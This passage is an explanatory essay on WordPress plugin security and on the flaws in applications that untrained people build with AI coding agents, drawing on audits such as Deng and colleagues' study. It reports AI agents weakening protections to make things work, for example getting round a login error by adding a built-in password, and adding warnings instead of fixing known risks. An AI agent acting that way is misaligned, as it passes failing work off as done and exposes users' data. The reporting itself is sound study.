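Maunder published the details the same day, reasoning that attackers were already using them. For a quick repair, he told owners to log in to their server with typed commands, search for every copy of the file and empty the list of permitted sites. Someone who had chosen WordPress to avoid programming might well have stopped at the first step. Maunder then decided that a patch was not enough and rewrote TimThumb line by line, leaving only the image-processing code recognisable. He and Ben Gillbanks, TimThumb's lead developer, combined their work as TimThumb 2.0, and Softpedia (2011) reported the update on 9 August.

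A good fix was available within about a week, but it did not reach every copy of TimThumb. Matt Mullenweg, WordPress's co-founder, explained why in *the timthumb saga* (2011). TimThumb came inside themes, so WordPress couldn't update it separately as it could a plugin. Even when a theme's designer released a corrected version, many site owners hesitated to install it because it would overwrite their own edits to the theme's files. Some themes had also renamed the file `thumb.php`, so a search for the usual name missed it. VaultPress, a paid security service that Mullenweg promoted in the same post, corrected the code on more than 700 customers' sites overnight, but *TimThumb Zero Day Vulnerability Affects Hundreds of WordPress Themes* suggests that many more sites were vulnerable.

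In November, the German press was reporting that thousands of WordPress blogs had been hacked, probably because of TimThumb. That month, Kurt Seifried (2011) answered a request on a security mailing list to give the flaw an official number. Wordfence, a security company that Maunder founded in 2012, was still blocking attacks on the flaw more than 12 years after its discovery. Its database entry, last updated in January 2024, lists 7,296 blocked attempts in 24 hours, most of which may have been automated requests to sites that never had the file.

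Attackers had used TimThumb to break into Gillbanks's own site the previous Friday. The accounts of TimThumb don't describe his training, and a professional could have made the same mistake, so the episode is better evidence of how little users could tell about the code they were running than of the risks of amateur programming. In a comment below his post, Mullenweg wrote that anybody could easily make a plugin or theme, and that success in the market depended more on design and marketing than on the quality of the code. Maunder knew a great deal about web servers but had bought the theme without noticing the problem.

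### How many flaws people find

Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counts 11,334 new vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might use) in WordPress software during 2025, 42 per cent more than in 2024. Plugins accounted for 91 per cent and themes for 9 per cent, while WordPress itself had only six, all minor. Developers had not released a fix for 46 per cent of the vulnerabilities by the time the details became public.

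Other companies measure the problem differently, but their figures suggest a similar one. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says 747 vulnerabilities remained unpatched at the end of March 2026. In one weekly report by SolidWP, 80 of 244 newly disclosed flaws, about a third, had no fix yet.

All three companies sell protection against these flaws, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Patchstack itself thought nearly two-thirds of the 11,334 flaws were unlikely to be exploited, and expected automated mass attacks on 17 per cent.

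The totals also depend on how hard people look for flaws. Patchstack and Wordfence both pay researchers who find them, and in one week of January 2026 Wordfence (2026) recorded 321 vulnerabilities that 89 researchers had helped to find. In 2025 Patchstack directed some of its researchers towards paid plugins and themes, which few outsiders had examined before, and it attributes much of that year's rise in severe flaws to them. So the 42 per cent increase doesn't show that plugins became 42 per cent less safe. The total also doesn't show what share of plugins are faulty, because one plugin may have several flaws and many paid plugins are not in WordPress.org's directory.

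Professionals write a lot of this software. Patchstack judged that 76 per cent of the flaws its researchers reported in products with a paid version could be used in real attacks. Its programme for the most dangerous flaws found 33 in paid products and 12 in free ones. One of the ten flaws that attackers tried most often in 2025 was in a payment plugin from WooCommerce, which belongs to Mullenweg's company, Automattic. None of these counts separates amateurs from professionals, so they can't show whose plugins are safer, but they support Mullenweg's 2011 remark that he had seen no correlation between a product's price and the quality of its code.

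Failures of access control, the rules that decide which user may see or change which data, were the most common targets of the attacks that Patchstack blocked. The careless version of the treasurer's plugin has this kind of flaw, because it shows everyone the full list of debtors. A firewall has trouble stopping such an attack because the request looks like ordinary use of the site. When Patchstack tested the defences of several hosting companies, they blocked only 26 per cent of its attacks, but Patchstack sells a competing product and so is not a neutral tester.

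### Checking the code before it spreads

The Plugins Team reviews every new plugin before it enters the directory. According to *A Year in the Plugins Team* (2026), the team reviewed 12,713 plugins in 2025 and found 59,137 issues, or between four and five per plugin. Some concerned security, and others were problems such as a name too similar to an existing plugin's. During an earlier backlog, one reviewer complained in WP Tavern's *WordPress Plugin Review Team Onboards New Members* of correcting "the same three or four errors" on more than 95 per cent of plugins. The team has since given authors a program that checks for common errors. *The WordPress Ecosystem is Growing* (2025) reports that running it automatically on submissions reduced the issues by 41 per cent.

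For most of the directory's history, this review covered only a plugin's first version, so an author could pass it, gather thousands of users and then release an update that nobody at WordPress.org had checked. In June 2026 WordPress.org began holding each release for 24 hours while AI models examined the changes, according to HostingAdvice's *WordPress Adds AI Plugin Reviews, Slowing Auto-Updates by 24 Hours*. WordPress.org later shortened the wait to six hours.

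*Automated security review for plugin releases*, a post by the Plugins Team, reports that on 28 July, soon after the new system began, someone added a backdoor (a hidden way in) to a plugin with about 20,000 active installations. The AI review gave the release a high risk score but could not block it. Wordfence alerted the team, which closed the plugin for downloads 26 minutes later. The waiting period had not ended, so the update system never sent the backdoor to any site. WordPress.org then changed the process so that a high score blocks a release automatically.

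The e-mail about a blocked release is useful to an amateur author. According to the handbook page *Automated Security Review*, it points to the file and line that caused concern. The page says that some of these warnings will be wrong, but that changing the code is almost always faster than waiting for a person to consider an appeal.

The delay also holds up security fixes. Patchstack found that attackers tried to exploit about half of the high-impact flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. When it gave more weight to the most heavily attacked flaws, the median time to attack was five hours, an hour less than the waiting period. A plugin's author can wait to announce a flaw until the fix has gone out, but the corrected code is public during the delay and may show attackers where to look.

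### Repairing and removing what people have installed

Site owners can let WordPress install plugin updates automatically. For a few very dangerous flaws, WordPress.org has also pushed updates to sites whose owners had not turned on automatic updates. Sending updates this way solves the problem the treasurer had with Visual Basic, when each corrected program had to go out on disks.

It works only if someone has written a fix and the site accepts it. Six of the ten flaws that attackers tried to exploit most often in 2025 dated from earlier years, and Patchstack's customers still had the outdated versions installed. Owners also neglect WordPress itself. W3Techs found that about 8 per cent of WordPress sites in May 2026 were running version 5 or older, four years after version 6 came out.

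If a plugin's author has vanished or won't repair it, the Plugins Team can close the plugin. This stops new downloads, but the copies on people's sites keep running. SolidWP tells owners to deactivate closed plugins, but they first have to find out that a plugin has been closed. WordPress.org could delete an abandoned plugin from every site it reaches, but then a shop might suddenly lose its checkout.

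Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws privately, get experts to inspect code whose author could never afford to hire them. Wordfence pays up to $31,200 for a vulnerability and charges the plugin's author nothing. But the author, who may be a hobbyist with another job, still has to fix the flaw and gets none of the bounty. Patchstack also saw a significant increase in 2025 in worthless reports that people had generated with AI in the hope of an easy reward. An author without much training could find it hard to tell these from real warnings.

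### The takeover of Advanced Custom Fields

A system that can send repairs to millions of sites can also send them other code. Advanced Custom Fields (ACF) is a plugin that lets site owners store extra kinds of information, such as the date each member joined a club. In October 2024 it had more than two million active installations. It belonged to WP Engine, a large hosting company that competes with Automattic. Mullenweg ran Automattic and personally managed WordPress.org.

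The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) describes the dispute between Automattic and WP Engine, drawing on sworn statements from both sides. In September 2024 Automattic demanded 8 per cent of WP Engine's revenue, in money or in staff time spent on WordPress, for the use of the WordPress trademarks. Mullenweg accused WP Engine of building a half-billion-dollar business on WordPress while giving nothing back. WP Engine refused the demand, and Mullenweg blocked it from WordPress.org, so it could no longer publish updates there for its own plugins.

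On 4 October Automattic told WP Engine about a security flaw in ACF. WP Engine called the flaw minor and had a fix ready three days later, but it had to ask an Automattic employee to upload it. On 12 October WordPress.org changed the name on the plugin's directory page to Secure Custom Fields and the author to WordPress.org, but kept ACF's reviews and download count. Site owners who clicked "update now" received the new plugin in place of ACF, and those with automatic updates received it without clicking anything.

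WordPress.org's announcement, *Secure Custom Fields* (2024), cited point 18 of the directory's guidelines and said that the new version fixed a security problem and removed advertisements for the paid edition. Mullenweg told the court that WP Engine's fix had been incomplete and that anyone who wanted ACF could still download it from the company. Users could indeed do so, but many would not have known they needed to. WordPress's code sets WordPress.org as the source of updates, and the ordinary settings don't let users change this.

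In December 2024 the judge ordered Automattic and Mullenweg to restore WP Engine's access and its control of ACF within 72 hours. She wrote that preventing "arbitrary disruption" from a corporate dispute was in the public interest, according to Gizmodo's *WPEngine Wins Injunction in War With WordPress Creator*. Mullenweg complied but said he was "disgusted and sickened" at having to provide free services to the company, according to WP Tavern's *WP Engine Regains WordPress.org Access and ACF Plugin Control Following Court Ruling*.

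In September 2025, the court in the wider case rejected WP Engine's antitrust claims but let other claims proceed, including one about replacing ACF on customers' sites (Post Status, *Matt Declares a Legal Win v. WP Engine*). A year later it let revised antitrust claims proceed, while Automattic won on seven other points (Montti, 2026, *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*). The court has not yet decided whether the remaining claims are true.

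The case is more worrying for amateurs because WP Engine is a professional company. By its own account, it built a separate update service for its hosting customers within days of the first block, and it could pay lawyers to get its listing back. A hobbyist whose plugin WordPress.org took over would probably have neither option. Some smaller developers chose to avoid that risk. WP Tavern's *Developers Remove Plugins From WordPress.org Repository After ACF Controversy* reports that the makers of Gravity PDF moved its main version to their own website and that Bill Erickson stopped hosting his plugins on WordPress.org. Plugins distributed elsewhere are safe from a takeover of their listing, but they don't get the security review that WordPress.org now gives every release.

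### AI and the review queue

AI has made plugins much quicker to write. The Plugins Team's posts show how fast submissions have grown.

| Period | New plugins submitted each week |
|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 100 to 150 |
| Early 2025 | just over 200 |
| End of 2025 | about 330 |
| March 2026 | over 500 |
| May 2026 | about 700 |

The number of plugins waiting for a first review rose from about 300 at the start of February 2026 to roughly 1,050 in mid-April. Three new reviewers had joined at the beginning of April, and with their help and some AI-assisted checks, the team cleared almost the whole queue within weeks of the peak. It did nearly 3,000 first reviews in May, up from about 1,100 in May 2025. The team says people are still essential for judging unusual cases and dealing with plugin authors, and in June it asked for more volunteers.

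In its review of 2025, the team wrote that many people had developed a plugin for the first time, and that AI had "lowered the barriers to entry without compromising plugin quality". It based this on not having lowered its standard for approval. The team's figures offer some support, since they imply that the average number of issues per plugin fell from about 5.7 in 2024 to 4.7 in 2025. But plugin authors also had better automatic checks by then, and a count of issues doesn't show how serious they were. The team hasn't published a count of AI-written plugins or compared their flaws with those in other plugins.

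Approval is also weak evidence that anyone will be maintaining a plugin in three years' time. For 38.7 per cent of the plugins reviewed in 2025, the author never replied to the reviewers. The team approved 5,415 plugins that year, about 43 per cent of those it reviewed. If people kept submitting 700 a week and the team approved the same share, the directory would gain more than 15,000 plugins a year, a quarter of its present size. AI could help developers write repairs, but only if they still read messages about their plugins.

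The queue doesn't include plugins that people generate for their own sites and never submit. Patchstack says web agencies already have AI write plugins on demand for their clients. No reviewer checks these plugins, and no bounty hunter is likely to see them. Until now, being rare has given such a plugin some protection, since an attacker who studied it would get into one website instead of 20,000. That protection will weaken as AI makes it easier to search for flaws one site at a time.

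## What are people without training building with AI?

Suppose the club's treasurer now describes the fee record in ordinary language and leaves the programming to an AI coding agent. The request might be: "Make a website where our 40 members can log in and see what they owe. The fee is $30 a year. I need to be able to record payments." The agent can build a working website from these three sentences, but it has to decide a great deal itself.

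### From a request to a website

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) divides the work into specification, implementation, iteration and deployment. During specification, the agent plans the site. It might choose a login page, a page that shows members what they owe, a payments page for the treasurer, and a database with separate tables for members and fees, like the one in Access.

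The agent then writes the files. It is a language model with tools for creating files and running commands, so it can also start the program and read the output. If the program stops with an error because the database has a column named `paid` and the page's code uses `amount_paid`, the agent reads the message, corrects the name and runs the program again. It repeats this until the errors stop.

Iteration begins when the treasurer tries the site, notices that it charges students the full $30, and types "students pay half". The agent changes the code and runs it again. Some people barely look at these changes. *(R)evolution of Programming* (Krings, Bohn and Ludwig, 2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined "vibe coding", as saying that he pasted in error messages "with no comment" and that this usually fixed the errors. Karpathy is a very experienced programmer, and he was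 talking about throwaway weekend projects.

In the last stage, the agent deploys the site by copying it to a server with a public address and connecting it to a database there.

### What the treasurer never decides

The agent has to settle many questions that the request did not mention.

| What the treasurer wrote | What the agent has to decide |
|---|---|
| "log in" | how members prove who they are, and how they reset a forgotten password |
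| "see what they owe" | whether a member can also get at other people's debts |
| "record payments" | who else can change a payment, and whether the old figure survives |
| nothing | which company stores the data, in which country, and who makes backups |

Who can read the debts may depend on a single rule. In one common type of database, the agent could write:

```
create policy "Read fees" on fees for select
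  using (member_id = auth.uid() or is_treasurer());
```

Here `auth.uid()` identifies the person who has logged in, and `is_treasurer()` is a function the agent has written elsewhere. The database will release a row only to the member it belongs to or to the treasurer. If the agent writes `using (true)` instead, the database will release every row to anyone whose request reaches it, including a stranger who bypasses the website. The website can look the same either way, because the page may pick out the right row before displaying it.

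Deng and colleagues examined a real login page that looked up the visitor's e-mail address and let the person in without checking a password. A comment in the code marked the password check as something to add later. The treasurer could ask an agent whether it had done something similar, but would have to think to ask. In September 2026 Lovable, a Swedish company that runs one of the most popular of these services, announced that it had bought the start-up Sutro to help people understand the software they build.

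### Where the agent works

Lovable and its competitors Bolt and Replit build a whole application in the browser and can host it too. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Lovable lets people build and host an application free, then sells them credits as the application grows. The treasurer doesn't have to handle files or rent a server, but the club then depends on Lovable for both the files and the server. In *How to Build Your Own AI App Builder Like Lovable*, Acharya (2026) builds a service of this kind using sandboxes, closed-off environments where generated code can run without affecting anything else.

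A general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, works on a folder of files, often through typed commands, and can write almost any kind of program. With one, the treasurer would have more control over where the site runs, but would have to choose a hosting company and open an account, even if the agent explained how.

Spreadsheet agents, such as Copilot in Excel and Claude for Excel, appear in a pane beside the workbook and write formulas and charts into it. The treasurer gets an ordinary workbook and can check its formulas as if a colleague had written them, but members can't log in to it.

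These products overlap. OpenAI offers a plugin for using Lovable inside ChatGPT, and in September 2026 Lovable began using Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the maker of Claude Code. The tools around the model still make a large difference. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed formulas, charts and other items from real workbooks, including some of Enron's, and asked AI systems to recreate them. Some requests were as short as "Create a scatter chart in Sheet1 using Age and BMI data", though the workbook had heights and weights but no BMI column.

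On 150 such short requests, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34 per cent right by the stricter of two measures when it controlled Excel through VBA, but only 19 per cent when it used a Python library. No other model did better than 34 per cent. Stronger models have come out since, so current agents probably do better.

### How many people use them

The most quoted figures are Lovable's own. Deng and colleagues report more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day as of early 2026. Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, had already given both numbers at a conference in November 2025, according to *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round* (Çıtak, 2025).

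The service has grown since. *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026), written by the company's head of growth, reports that in November 2026 Lovable had 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and applications built with it received more than a billion visits a month.

Many of these projects may be first attempts that someone quickly abandoned. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reported 60 million projects and over 900 million monthly visits in August. That averages about 15 visits per project per month, and a small number of popular sites probably receive most of them.

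Deng and colleagues give a better idea of what the more serious projects look like. They searched GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, for projects made with Claude Code or Lovable. They kept 9,041 in which AI had written at least 90 per cent of the code and which had some documentation and at least ten recorded changes. About 96 per cent were web applications, and 11 per cent were running at a public address. The median project had 8,254 lines of code and 8.4 days between its first and last recorded changes.

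Some of that code is probably standard, since many of the projects used a library that copies in ready-made buttons and menus. Even so, reading the median project would take more than 80 hours at 100 lines an hour, a suitable pace for human inspectors, and an author who can't program is unlikely to try. However, the researchers didn't record the authors' training, and programmers are especially likely to keep their work on GitHub.

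People also use Lovable inside large companies. In *Now you can have an agent navigate it*, Constantin (2026) reports that, according to a co-founder, two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use it, often after staff found it themselves. Lovable itself says only that it has reached employees at nearly two-thirds of these companies, which could include companies where just one employee has used it. Customers describe using it for internal training tools, a campaign planner and a system for business reviews. Lovable now also offers companies a way to clean up abandoned applications.

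### How many are untrained?

Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) says 80 per cent of the people building on the service are in "self-identified non-technical roles". The survey behind the report had more than 14,300 respondents, according to Business Insider's *5 Surprising Things We Just Learned About the People Who Use Lovable* (2026). More than 37 per cent of users had over ten years' experience in their own field, and 82 per cent were men.

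This is weak evidence about users' training. A founder or designer can have a non-technical role and a computing degree, and more than a third of the users work in technology. The respondents are less than 0.2 per cent of eight million users. The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* points out that nobody has audited the figures and that a survey of active users tends to attract enthusiasts. Lovable also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it advertises that people can build software without knowing how to code.

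Other services may have a different mix of users. In Sacra's *Marketing executive at Bolt.new on AI code editor adoption patterns*, a former Bolt executive says the company expected marketers and technical writers, but many early users were experienced developers who wanted to build the visible parts of websites faster. The executive also said that people usually had to work with the code themselves to make the result usable.

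Most Lovable users are probably not employed as programmers. The number who have also had no training is unknown, so multiplying eight million by 80 per cent would not give the number of non-professionals.

### Products that found customers

Most users hope to earn money from what they build. In Lovable's survey, 54.6 per cent said they were building a business and 24.6 per cent had a side project they wanted to make money from, but 60.5 per cent had earned nothing so far. Lovable says some users have taken in five- or six-figure sums, but doesn't say how many.

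The best-documented case is Plinq, a Brazilian service that lets women check whether a man they might date has a criminal record. Its founder, Sabrine Matos, was a marketer with no technical background, according to Plushcap's summary of a case study that Lovable published. The website opened in June 2025 and had more than 10,000 users within three months. LatamList's *Plinq raises $254K to launch safety app for women in Brazil* later reported over 60,000 users and nearly 85,000 searches. By then the company had a team of ten, so Matos may no longer have been doing the technical work.

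Plinq's income is less clear. *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product* (Brodzinski, 2026) compares Lovable's early claim that Plinq had $450,000 in annual recurring revenue with a later report that it had taken in about $100,000 over six months. Start-ups often calculate annual recurring revenue by multiplying one month's sales by 12. At the rate Lovable claimed, Plinq would have taken in $225,000 in six months. Osika, the head of Lovable, also has a financial stake in Plinq, one of Lovable's success stories.

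FrameSage's co-founder, Munck af Rosenschöld, worked as a project manager at a pharmaceutical company and had never programmed outside school. According to a Forbes article on Magzter, he built the underlying system in ten days with Lovable, and the business had its first $50,000 in revenue within a few months. The revenue shows that customers were willing to pay for it, but not whether they stayed.

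WNTD, a British app for finding clothes, has reached more people. Lovable says the app has hundreds of thousands of customers and has raised £3 million. Its builder, Lex Deak, had been founding companies for over 25 years, which probably helped attract both the customers and the money. Lovable doesn't say whether Deak could program.

Brodzinski argues that nobody has yet built a lasting product by vibe coding alone. He followed up on two more businesses that had reported fast growth. Quicktables had been sold without publicity, and Lumoo had stopped mentioning its target of €1 million a year. This is poor evidence that either business failed, and all of these companies are too new to have lasted long. The follow-up is still useful because the early figures came from companies that wanted publicity.

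### How people work with an agent

People without training can often judge an AI-built application by looking at it. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that an application with buttons and pages can take a long time to write but is often easy to check by using it. It also reports that people who had done better in computer science and could write well were better at vibe coding. In *From Prompting to Verification*, non-coders said they used vibe coding mainly because it made building software possible for them, while novices wanted to learn and experiment.

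Writing down the requirements first is one way to use those writing skills. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman who built an app that she and her colleagues needed for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, had Google's AI Studio build the app from it, tested the result and got the bugs corrected, all in Romanian. The AI made significant mistakes. She had built more than 20 smaller things during an online course, so she knew more about the tools than most beginners.

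An agent can also ask for the requirements. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, published in July 2026 by Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft, tested this approach in Excel with 24 people who used spreadsheets regularly, understood formulas and had tried AI tools before. Each person did two similar tasks, such as making a household budget and a personal schedule, with about 15 minutes for each. In one task, the agent started editing the workbook immediately. In the other, it used Plan Mode, where it asked questions, proposed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps, and could not change the workbook until the user approved.

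| Average per task | Plan Mode | Immediate editing |
|---|---|---|
| Different requirements that the user gave | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Messages spent on refining the finished workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Time taken | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. They mostly preferred Plan Mode, although the workbooks they produced with and without it had similar contents and satisfied them about equally. People who liked to adjust a workbook as they went were less keen on planning. One said that without a plan "You can just change your mind on the fly". Jeremy had built his business plans that way in 1990.

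The study was small, and only Plan Mode came with a demonstration of its buttons, which may have influenced people's preferences. Kumar and colleagues compared the contents of the workbooks but did not assess whether the formulas were right. Most participants said they could have made their spreadsheets without AI, so they were better placed to judge a plan than someone building a first database. Microsoft has since added Plan Mode to Copilot in Excel.

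In principle, questions like these could bring up decisions that the treasurer never sees, such as who may read the list of debts. But the researchers had told the agent to keep technical details out of the plan and, whenever a user skipped a question, to make an assumption and state it in the plan. Fourteen of the 24 participants accepted the first plan unchanged.

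## How sound is the software that people build with AI?

The club's treasurer can check the new website by logging in and comparing a few members' debts with the old spreadsheet. This would reveal a wrong fee, but not that anyone can retrieve the whole list from the database. Researchers have studied security flaws like this one much more than wrong answers or the cost of upkeep.

### An audit of 200 applications

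The most detailed evidence comes from Deng and colleagues. Of the 9,041 projects they collected, 984 were web applications running at a public address, and they picked 200 of these at random. They had two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, audit each application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The four audits of each application together produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws across the sample.

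Many reports described the same flaw, so the researchers merged the duplicates. They also removed flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125. Another agent then traced whether a visitor's input could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless test on the live website. This left 1,287 flaws, which two researchers examined independently. They kept the 1,186 that both judged an attacker could use.

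The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91 per cent), with an average of about six per application. They rated 66 per cent of the flaws critical or high in severity. Applications with more than 20,000 lines of code averaged 12.4 flaws, compared with 2.1 for those with up to 5,000 lines, but the smaller applications had almost four times as many flaws per line.

Broken access control was the most common problem, accounting for 339 flaws and affecting 64 per cent of the applications. More than three-quarters of these flaws were in code that runs on the server, where someone trying out the pages would not see them. The next most common problems were injection, where a program treats text from a visitor as a command, and failures to check who a visitor is.

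The auditing agents probably didn't miss much. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the results and found no further flaws, and the agents found 95.7 per cent of the known flaws in a practice application. However, many of the 200 applications may have had few users, in which case even a critical flaw would expose little.

The 91 per cent is harder to apply to untrained builders, because programmers made an unknown share of the applications. The researchers also didn't audit human-written applications in the same way. They cite industry figures in which broken access control affects only 3.74 per cent of applications, but warn against a direct comparison because the scope and methods were so different. Newer versions have since replaced the agents that wrote these applications.

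### The Lovable flaw

An earlier flaw in sites built with Lovable shows how access control fails. On a conventional website, the browser sends each request to a program on the server, which checks who the visitor is before looking anything up. In a Lovable site, much of the program runs in the browser and calls an outside database service directly, so the database has to make the check itself. Doing this with rules like the one that releases a fee only to the member it belongs to is called row-level security.

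In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports finding on 20 March 2025 that Lovable applications often lacked secure rules of this kind, or had rules that didn't match what the pages were supposed to allow.

According to *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attackers could read or write to any table of an affected site without logging in. On the club's site, someone could have copied the members' e-mail addresses or marked their own fee as paid. *PT-2025-23236* (2025), an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and reports that it exposed more than 170 applications.

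Lovable disputes the entry because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That may be a fair reading of the contract, but the treasurer can hardly maintain a rule without knowing it exists. Deng and colleagues describe a more general version of this mismatch, in which the agent does most of the design while the user remains responsible for its security.

### Leaks since then

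One of the best-known cases is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said that AI had written all of its code. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), a Chinese article on the dangers of AI-built applications, reports that the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. The database held 35,000 e-mail addresses, private messages and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords and could have been used to post as the agents. The article doesn't describe the founder's training, so the case is evidence about the risks of using code that nobody has read, but not necessarily about software built by people without training.

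Two larger surveys suggest that such leaks are common. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that researchers at UpGuard, a security company, could read 16,326 databases without a password. Supabase, the service that Lovable sites most often use, hosted all of them. More than half contained personal data, and UpGuard blamed applications built by AI agents. *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page from Abbi Labs, which sells scans for such flaws, reports that UpGuard had checked about 300,000 websites, which means that about 5 per cent of them were open.

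A German security company, Crissy Field, found a higher rate among Lovable projects. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the company examined 34,545 projects that used Supabase and that 24,664 of them sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Many of these were presumably working as intended, since a shop has to show its price list to everybody. More worryingly, 7,403 projects, or 21 per cent of all those examined, sent records that included e-mail addresses. Some of the addresses may have been public contact details, but the records also included more than 80,000 profiles from a forum.

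Some leaks happen because a tool makes applications public by default. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools had this default, so an employee could publish an internal application by leaving the setting unchanged.

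A better default can protect people who never look at the settings. Abbi Labs reports that since 30 October 2026, Supabase has not automatically made new tables available through its data interface. Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that AI agents create 60 per cent of new Supabase databases, so the change affects many builders who have never opened Supabase themselves. But existing tables keep their old access, and an agent can still make a new table available with too loose an access rule.

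Even a careful builder can't prevent security flaws in the service used to build the software. In April 2026 a flaw in Lovable's platform gave outsiders access to chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects, according to the OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026). Lovable denied that there had been a data breach.

### How the flaws got in

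Deng and colleagues also looked for the cause of each flaw. Two of them read the faulty code, the comments around it and the history of changes, and independently described what had gone wrong. They identified eight kinds of failure, which fall into three classes. In memory defects, a safeguard did not carry through to the rest of the project or to its release. In objective defects, getting something to work took priority over making it safe. In knowledge defects, the agent or the user didn't recognise what safety required.

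| Class | What went wrong | An example | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A protection didn't reach the whole program | A new access check left 11 older functions open | 110 |
| Memory | Nobody finished a temporary part | A login page never got its password check | 50 |
| Objective | The design suited a demonstration | The browser stored secret tokens in an easily reversible code | 174 |
| Objective | A repair weakened a protection | The agent got round a login error by adding a built-in password | 100 |
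| Knowledge | The program broke an unstated safety rule | A page displayed outside text without making it harmless | 658 |
| Knowledge | The agent left a step to the user | The user published a database backup along with the code | 72 |
| Knowledge | The code relied on an invented technical fact | It called an encryption function that doesn't exist | 13 |
| Knowledge | The agent followed an unsafe instruction | It hid a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher | 9 |

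In more than half of the flaws, the software broke a rule that the user had not mentioned. A programmer might supply such rules from experience, but the agent often did not. The treasurer's three-sentence request also leaves out such rules.

The objective defects show how a later change can undo earlier work. Suppose a member can't log in and the treasurer pastes the error message to the agent. The agent might fix the real fault, or it might get rid of the message by letting everyone in. A treasurer who tests only whether the member can now log in would accept either repair.

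The researchers inferred these causes from what remained in the projects. They could identify an unsafe instruction, for example, only if someone had saved it with the code or a comment referred to it, so the count of nine is probably too low.

### What better requests changed

To find out what would reduce the flaws, the researchers chose 70 of them and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They asked an agent for the same feature again and checked whether the flaw came back. They tried eight setups three times each for every flaw, a total of 1,680 runs. The standard setup used a short request and GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-tier OpenAI model, and each of the other seven changed one thing.

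| Arrangement | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Request also asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request also asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request also asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Standard arrangement | 25.7% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

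Asking for a website that is ready for production was the most effective change and also the easiest, since a treasurer who knows nothing about security can do it. The security instructions worked almost as well, and somebody else can write those. Detailed technical instructions made security much worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. A treasurer who copies technical advice from the web without understanding it could therefore end up with a less safe site.

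Replacing the weakest model with the middle one helped, but moving up to the strongest did not help further. Differences of two or three percentage points are too small to mean much, since each row covers only 210 runs.

The 25.7 per cent doesn't show that newer agents avoid three-quarters of their predecessors' flaws. The researchers chose only flaws that had already occurred, and an older agent given a second chance would sometimes have avoided them too. In 22 per cent of cases, three identical runs did not all give the same result. The researchers also checked only for the original flaw or a similar one, so they could have missed other kinds of flaw that a run introduced.

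In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw came back, the agent had explicitly mentioned the risk and still produced unsafe code. Often it added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw. A programmer may act on the warning, but someone who doesn't read the code may never see it. The researchers recommend that agents block the release until someone has dealt with the risk.

### Would people have written safer code?

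Researchers have compared AI code with human code mostly in small pieces. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took functions, which are short named blocks of code, from public projects and had AI models write each one again from its description, giving 787,562 pairs. In Python and Java, automatic checkers raised more security warnings, and more severe ones, about the AI versions. In C, where programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, the human versions had more of the severe warnings.

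In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied code that people had kept. They searched public projects for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", then matched the AI code with human code of similar length, written before the same project started using AI. The AI code had 10.0 warnings per 1,000 lines and the human code had 13.6. Both had almost the same rate of high-risk warnings, just over one per 2,000 lines.

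The results may differ because developers had reviewed and edited the code in the second study, whereas the first used what the models produced. If so, AI code may be about as safe as human code once a programmer has checked it, but that would not help the treasurer, who has no programmer to check it. The two studies also used different checkers and mostly different models, however, so review may not be the reason.

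Neither study compares whole applications, in which each function can be correct but lack a rule about who may use it. A fair test would give the same request to untrained people with an AI agent and to professional programmers, then audit both sets of websites, but none of these researchers has done that.

### Wrong results and later repairs

There is less evidence on whether AI-built applications do their jobs correctly. When Claude Code converted the shopping-mall system, most of its failures were omissions. An application that works may still be unsafe. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that more than 70 per cent of the working code that agents wrote in its tests contained flaws an attacker could exploit, though those agents are now old.

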